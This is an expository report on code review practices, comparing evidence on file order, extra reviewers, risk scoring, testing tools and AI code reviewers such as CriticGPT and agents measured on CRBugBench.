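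Reviewers may prefer a practice that doesn't help them find more defects. In the survey, 63.9% of reviewers were concerned or unsure about whether file order affects their ability to find bugs, but most of them had answered "maybe". Only about 8% said that it had.

Few experiments have directly tested whether a better file order helps reviewers find more defects. The jEdit experiment compared good and bad orders, but it had only 18 participants and was inconclusive. Reviewers found the discount bug more often when it was in the first file than in the last, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Moving one file to the front pushes another back, so a new order helps only if the files moved to the front are more likely to have defects.

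Suppose one file has a 30% chance of containing a defect and another has a 10% chance. If reviewers find 61% of defects in the file they review first and 36% in the file they review last, as they did with the discount bug, the expected detection rate is 55% with the riskier file first and 42% with it last. If both files are equally risky, the order doesn't change the rate. The real gain may well be smaller, because position made no significant difference for the missing "break".

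Sorting by dependency is meant to put related code close together so that reviewers can compare it. This might help with delocalised defects, but only if both parts are in the diff. In the survey, 21.8% of reviewers said that it was hard to check whether a change was complete, and one described this as looking for "errors of omission". Reordering the changed files wouldn't show the reviewer the refund function, because the agent didn't change it. Links to related code outside the diff could, and developers asked for them.

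### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a given defect and works independently. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When *p* is 0.4, a second reviewer raises the share of defects found from 40% to 64%, and a third raises it to 78%.

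A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose half the defects are easy to find and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. One reviewer finds 40% of the defects on average. Two reviewers find 91% of the easy defects but only 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall, because the second reviewer mostly finds what the first has already found.

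| Chance that one reviewer finds a defect | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every defect | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% for half of the defects, 10% for the rest | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| 100% for two fifths of the defects, 0% for the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The expected share of defects that two reviewers both miss is (1 − the average of *p*)² plus the variance of *p* across defects. In the second row, this is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. A second reviewer therefore adds less when defects vary more in difficulty.

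Reviewers who rely on each other can lose the entire benefit of having a second reviewer. If each reviewer's chance of finding a defect fell from 40% to about 23%, two independent reviewers would find no more than one careful reviewer. A tendency to miss the same defects may be another reason the number of reviewers made no detectable difference in the Chromium OS data.

For some defects, giving one reviewer a good instruction helps more than adding a second reviewer. Based on the rates in the security experiment, at least one of two independent reviewers with no instruction would find the logged password about 6% of the time and MD5 about 38% of the time. A single reviewer with the instruction found them 46% and 61% of the time. A team with two reviewers could combine the practices by asking one to look for security faults and the other to check what else in the program depends on the changed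 behaviour. This should reduce the overlap between their reviews, though none of the experiments above tested it.

### Review coverage and risk

The second reviewer could instead read a change nobody else has read. Suppose a team has 100 changes with one defect each and time for 100 reviews, and each review has a 0.4 chance of finding the defect. One review per change finds 40 defects on average. Two reviews on each of 50 changes find 32, because the other 50 changes get no review.

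Review coverage is the share of changes that somebody has reviewed. Rahman and colleagues cite work by McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who found that differences in coverage correlate with software quality. This supports reviewing more changes, but like the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed commits, it can't show that the extra reviews prevented defects. Coverage also counts approvals from people who barely looked at the code, so a team can raise it without finding more defects.

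Spreading reviews evenly is best only if the changes are equally risky. If a change has *r* defects on average and a reviewer finds each one with probability *p*, a first review finds *rp* defects on average, and an independent second review finds another *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.4, a second review of one change finds more defects on average than a first review of another only if the change reviewed twice has more than 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as many defects. The threshold is higher if reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

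To use this rule, a team has to estimate risk before anyone reads the code. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a model that learns from past changes and estimates how likely a new one is to cause a serious incident. Meta describes using the score to hold back the riskiest changes at sensitive times, such as weekends. That use doesn't show how many more defects would be found if those changes went to a more careful reviewer.

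A score like this could still help a team that can't read everything choose the riskiest changes to review. In the earlier example of the shop's 200 pull requests, doing so nearly doubled the share of defects found. But the score can miss risks that are absent from the record the model learns from. A slow loss from excessive refunds may never count as an incident, so the model wouldn't learn to treat changes like the discount feature as risky. The record also becomes harder to interpret once a team acts on the scores. If reviewers catch most of the defects in high-scoring changes, those changes will cause few incidents, and a model trained on the results may give similar changes low scores. To check for both problems, the team could have people carefully review a random sample of low-scoring changes.

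### Leaving some defects to tools

Static analysis tools such as SonarQube, which check code without running it, can flag a missing "break", uses of MD5 and many SQL injections in every file, even when the reviewer is tired. But Braz and colleagues cite research finding that developers seldom adopt security analysis tools because they find them confusing.

The defects that remain are harder to find on average, so reviewers' detection rate can fall even though fewer defects escape. In the earlier example, where 10 of a change's 20 defects have a familiar pattern, reviewers find 43% and about 11 escape. If a tool first removes 8 of the familiar ones, reviewers find only 28% of the rest, but about 9 escape. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would think review had become worse.

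Mutation testing looks for gaps in the tests. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, the tests are checking that behaviour. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tool can show it to the reviewer as a question about the mutated line.

Mutation testing would suit the discount bug, in which the code gave 10% off only to customers above level 2. A mutant might also give the discount at level 2. If no test covers a customer at exactly that level, the mutant survives, and the reviewer learns that the tests don't check what such a customer should pay. She can then find the correct rule in the comment above the method.

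The technique fails if the tests contain the same mistake as the code. If the agent wrote a test in which a level 2 customer pays full price, that test fails on the mutant, and the tool reports nothing. The tool would also miss the refund fault if it mutated only the lines in the diff. Some mutants don't change what the program does, so no test could catch them, and reviewers waste time working this out.

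An executable specification states what the program must do in a form that a computer can check. For the shop, one rule could be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid for the item. A program could then generate thousands of orders with different prices, discounts and returns, and report any that break the rule. This would catch the refund fault whichever file it is in, so it helps with the kind of defect that reviewers of a diff are worst at finding.

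Somebody has to think of the rule first, but that may be easier than finding the fault, because a person can write the rule without knowing how the discount feature works or that the refund function exists. The rule is also short enough to review carefully. If the agent writes it, a person should check it against what the shop wants rather than against the agent's code, which may contain the same misunderstanding.

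The experiments on instructions, checklists, tests, comments and file order all used code written by people. The security instruction should carry over best to AI-generated changes, since a call to MD5 looks the same whether a person or an agent wrote it.

| Practice | Defects it may help with | Strength of evidence | Did the evidence include agent-written code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instruction | Security flaws that reviewers can recognise | Good for two flaws, with a large effect in a randomised experiment | No |
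| Checklist | Faults named on the list | Mixed, with several null results | No |
| Guided checklist | Possibly defects in small changes | Weak, with no significant overall effect | No |
| Reading tests first | Defects in tests | One experiment, with no gain for production code | No |
| Showing earlier comments | Bugs that people don't usually look for | One experiment | No |
| Riskiest files first | Defects in files that would otherwise come last | Indirect, since position mattered for one of two bugs | No |
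| Sorting files by dependency | Possibly delocalised defects within the diff | Weak, with a strong preference but an inconclusive experiment | No |
| Second independent reviewer | Defects that some reviewers notice and others miss | Sound arithmetic, but no detectable effect in Chromium OS | No |
| Higher review coverage | Any that reviewers can find | Correlation only | No |
| Review by risk | Defects like those behind past incidents | Plausible, but no measured effect on detection | No |
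| Mutation testing | Faults in behaviour that the tests don't check | Reasoning from how it works | No |
| Static analysis | Faults with a known pattern | Good for finding such faults, but effect on reviewers not measured | Yes, SonarQube found bugs in agents' merged fixes |
| Executable specification | Any violation of a stated rule, including delocalised defects | One large case, in which existing tests served as the specification | Yes, the port of Bun |

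## Adding AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can comment on anything, whereas a static analysis tool reports only faults that somebody has written a rule for. Teams use AI reviewers in three ways. Some show the AI's comments to the human reviewer, some have the author address them before a human reviews the change, and some merge changes that only an AI has reviewed. The company that tripled its pull requests eventually used AI review on most changes and left a third without human review.

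### Human reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Tufano and colleagues tested how people review code when they see an AI's review first. Their 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, did 72 reviews of programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in these programs. A third of the reviews started from scratch, and a third started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers simulated a perfect AI reviewer by writing a review that listed every planted issue and telling participants that it was automatically generated.

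| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Participants kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 reported. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the planted issues on average, so participants added few of their own. If they had found half of the planted issues that GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%.

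This doesn't prove that GPT-4's review made people search less. If GPT-4 found the same easy issues that people find anyway, the total would have stayed near 50% however hard they looked. Better evidence is that people who had the review tended to stay near the places mentioned in it, while people who started from scratch commented on a wider range of lines.

Participants with GPT-4's review reported more low-severity issues but did not find more high-severity ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6. Only about 14 of the 48 planted issues were functional defects, so a severe issue wasn't necessarily one that made the program misbehave.

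The experiment was small, and the 95% range for the effect of GPT-4's review runs from halving the odds of finding a planted issue to doubling them. A reviewer who finds 50% of the planted issues unaided might find anywhere from 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they were perfect, because participants had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the person has finished reviewing. On GitHub, the AI usually reviews first. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that the median wait for an AI review of an agent's pull request was 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed it and 4.7 minutes when the same product did.

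GPT-4 is long out of date, but there seems to be no later trial of this kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias as work that researchers need to do. Participants adopted nearly everything in the perfect review, so people who start from an AI's review will probably find a larger share of defects as the AI improves. But the perfect review contained no false claims, so the result doesn't show whether people would reject them.

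### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported a similar pattern for OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. They tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least one time in three, which made the test harder for the AI. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each answer.

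CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so most of the detection came from the model, and the contractors mainly removed false alarms.

The contractors were weaker reviewers than a team's own developers would be. OpenAI found that they wrote few comments without help and sometimes didn't know the libraries in the code. McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely have beaten the models of the time.

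### Fixing the AI's findings before a person looks

If the author deals with the AI's comments before human review, the reviewer doesn't have to read them, and they can't influence where she looks. She also sees better code, provided the author acts on the comments.

Developers on GitHub have often ignored AI reviewers' comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared comments from four AI tools with human comments in the same projects over the same periods. About 60% of the human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. Tools that commented on particular lines prompted changes more often than those that commented on a whole file. Most of these tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, from March 2026, reports a smaller gap,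 with developers adopting 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

Authors may ignore a comment because it is wrong or trivial, or because they haven't read it, so these figures don't measure how many comments were correct. Ignored comments still limit how much the AI can help. If it finds 60 of 100 defects and the author fixes a sixth of those, 90 defects remain when the human reviewer starts. Authors probably fix real defects more often than they accept style suggestions, in which case fewer would remain.

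### How many bugs current agents find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark for testing whether AI can review code with little or no human supervision. It contains 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the pull request that had introduced it. The researchers used language models to filter the candidates, and when they checked 40 by hand, 37 were valid.

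The AI reviewer receives the project's code, the description and the diff, without being told that there is a bug. It ranks its comments by severity. Three language models then judge whether any of the top five describes the known bug.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. The 64.2% is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer, because people had approved all the changes containing those bugs. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

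Recall (the share of known bugs found) on open-source changes may be too high an estimate for a company's own code. The open-source changes go back to 2015, so the models may have seen some of the later fixes in training. Yang and colleagues also tested four models on 800 pull requests from two large private repositories, which weren't in the training data. Recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower there. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

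The researchers also estimate, without having tested such a team, that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They took half of the bugs from human reviewers' comments, so they count people as having caught that half. Adding 64.2% of the other half gives 82.1%. The estimate assumes that people would still catch the same bugs when shown an AI's comments, which Tufano's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

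Most of the authors work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot. They ran the models through Copilot's command-line version and found that it did better than Anthropic's Claude Code, so the vendor was evaluating its own tool.

Between February and July 2026, the best recall rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. Much of the gain came from longer reviews, as the next table shows. The table averages the two halves of the benchmark.

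| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug found in the first comment | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| Bug found in the first three | 46.9% | 63.3% |
| Bug found in the first five | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Average number of comments | 2.3 | 6.3 |

A developer who reads only the first comment gains 6 percentage points from the newer model, while one who reads five gains 24. CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the other comments are false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the longer list is worth reading. A comment that doesn't match the known bug could be mistaken, or it could point to a real defect that nobody had noticed.

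### Changes that defeat the agents

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to identify which bugs the agents missed. The last column of this table converts their odds ratios into the chance that an agent finds a bug it would otherwise find half the time.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger diff (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| More kinds of change mixed together | 0.80 | 44% |
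| The change is a bug fix instead of a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |

AI reviewers and people both struggle with large changes and with bugs that aren't visible in the diff, so a team can't rely on AI reviewers to make up for oversized pull requests. But human reviewers in Chromium OS were more likely to catch a security defect in a bug fix than in other changes, while the agents did worse on bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

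The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%, so most failures came after they had opened the right file. Only 8% of their steps involved running code, and most of the rest were reading and searching.

False descriptions can also mislead AI reviewers, just as they can mislead people. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the change's description both gave the intended behavior of a condition. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change.

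CRBugBench probably contains few bugs like the refund fault, because the researchers traced each escaped bug to the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines. The discount feature never changed the refund function, so this method would attribute the fault to an older pull request that didn't cause it, or the filters would discard the case.

### AI review without a person

A team that lets an AI approve changes on its own needs to know how often the AI accepts wrong changes and rejects correct ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports both rates, measured in November 2026. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests.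 The models could run the code and write their own tests, and the researchers varied the setting that controls how much work a model does.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

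The models raised few false alarms but accepted nearly half of the wrong patches even at high effort. If one patch in six is wrong before review, about 9% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort are wrong. Its approval multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by 0.48, compared with 0.56 for the illustrative human reviewer in the section on approvals.

The wrong patches were unusually hard to catch because any that the original tests could detect had already been removed. Some may not have been wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the failing tests and judged that the original request clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches and did not require it for 32. Shen and colleagues say that a person should repeat this check. If some of the 32 were acceptable solutions, the models were right to accept them.

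Opus also seemed to have memorised many of Django's official fixes. It accepted wrong patches in 71% of the reviews where memorisation seemed decisive, compared with 46% of the others. Harder patches could explain the difference, but a model may also check a patch less carefully when it recognises the fix.

Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check code before it goes out. They therefore have a commercial interest in AI review, although their results don't make a strong case for it. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams should leave AI review unsupervised only for narrow changes that can do little harm.

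### Rules that aren't in the code

Some code is wrong only because it breaks a rule that isn't stated in the code. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, ran three small experiments to test whether AI reviewers notice such bugs. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times.

In the first experiment the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the bugs broke rules from fields such as insurance and finance. At first the comments in the code happened to state those rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with its comments. After Zietsman removed the rules from the comments, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates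 that bond traders don't use. In all five runs it raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

The third experiment used four AI reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini flagged the error in all five runs, while Claude's reviews confidently gave the swapped values as the rule in all five. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and no model flagged it in any run.

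These samples are very small. Five runs on one function show how consistent a model is on that function, so the third experiment is closer to a sample of five than of 100. Zietsman chose the faults to test his hypothesis and had no human reviewers for comparison. A programmer with no aviation experience would probably have missed the fuel rule too.

Automated scenarios that specified the correct results caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman already knew the bugs when he prepared the scenarios. This suggests that an AI reviewer needs obscure rules in writing. A company's private rules are the extreme case, because no model can have learned them in training. If the shop doesn't allow discount codes on gift cards, a colleague may remember this when she reads the diff, but an AI reviewer can apply the rule only if someone has written it down somewhere the AI will read.

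### When similar models write and review

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same mistakes twice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, notices and fixes 60 as it works, and submits the other 40. A reviewer that finds 60% of mistakes independently of the author would catch 24 of the 40, but one that notices exactly the same mistakes as the author would catch none. A fresh copy of the same model would probably fall in between, since it doesn't share the reasoning that led to the author's mistakes.

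AI review of AI-written code is already common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 248,641 public pull requests written by one AI product and reviewed by at least one. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products, so there is no sign that it reviews its own work more leniently. But the researchers didn't match the pull requests by size or difficulty, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect.

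Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they couldn't assess shared blind spots because they didn't know which defects the changes contained or which models the products ran. Two products can use the same model, and one can use several. They also couldn't tell whether a person had reviewed the same changes. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that run on the same model as the code's author, a related model, and an unrelated one.

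Zietsman's experiments don't settle the question either, because he reviewed planted bugs instead of mistakes that a model had made and failed to notice. His results do suggest that different models miss partly different bugs. Gemini caught the fuel rule that Claude got wrong. Claude always found a faulty check on ship identification numbers that Amazon's tool never found, even though that tool was built on a Claude model.

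CRBugBench has the best evidence on whether more AI reviewers help. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in its top five comments. When another agent combined the findings of three copies, the figure rose to 60.8%. If the copies had missed bugs independently of each other, the three together would have found about 92%. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings, but the copies evidently missed many of the same bugs.

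Mixing three different models did no better, with a recall of 59.8%. Reviewers from different companies may miss more of the same bugs than Zietsman's examples suggest, at least for ordinary bugs in open-source code. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking one copy for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its recall to 62.7% at roughly the original cost, but it also gave people more findings to read.
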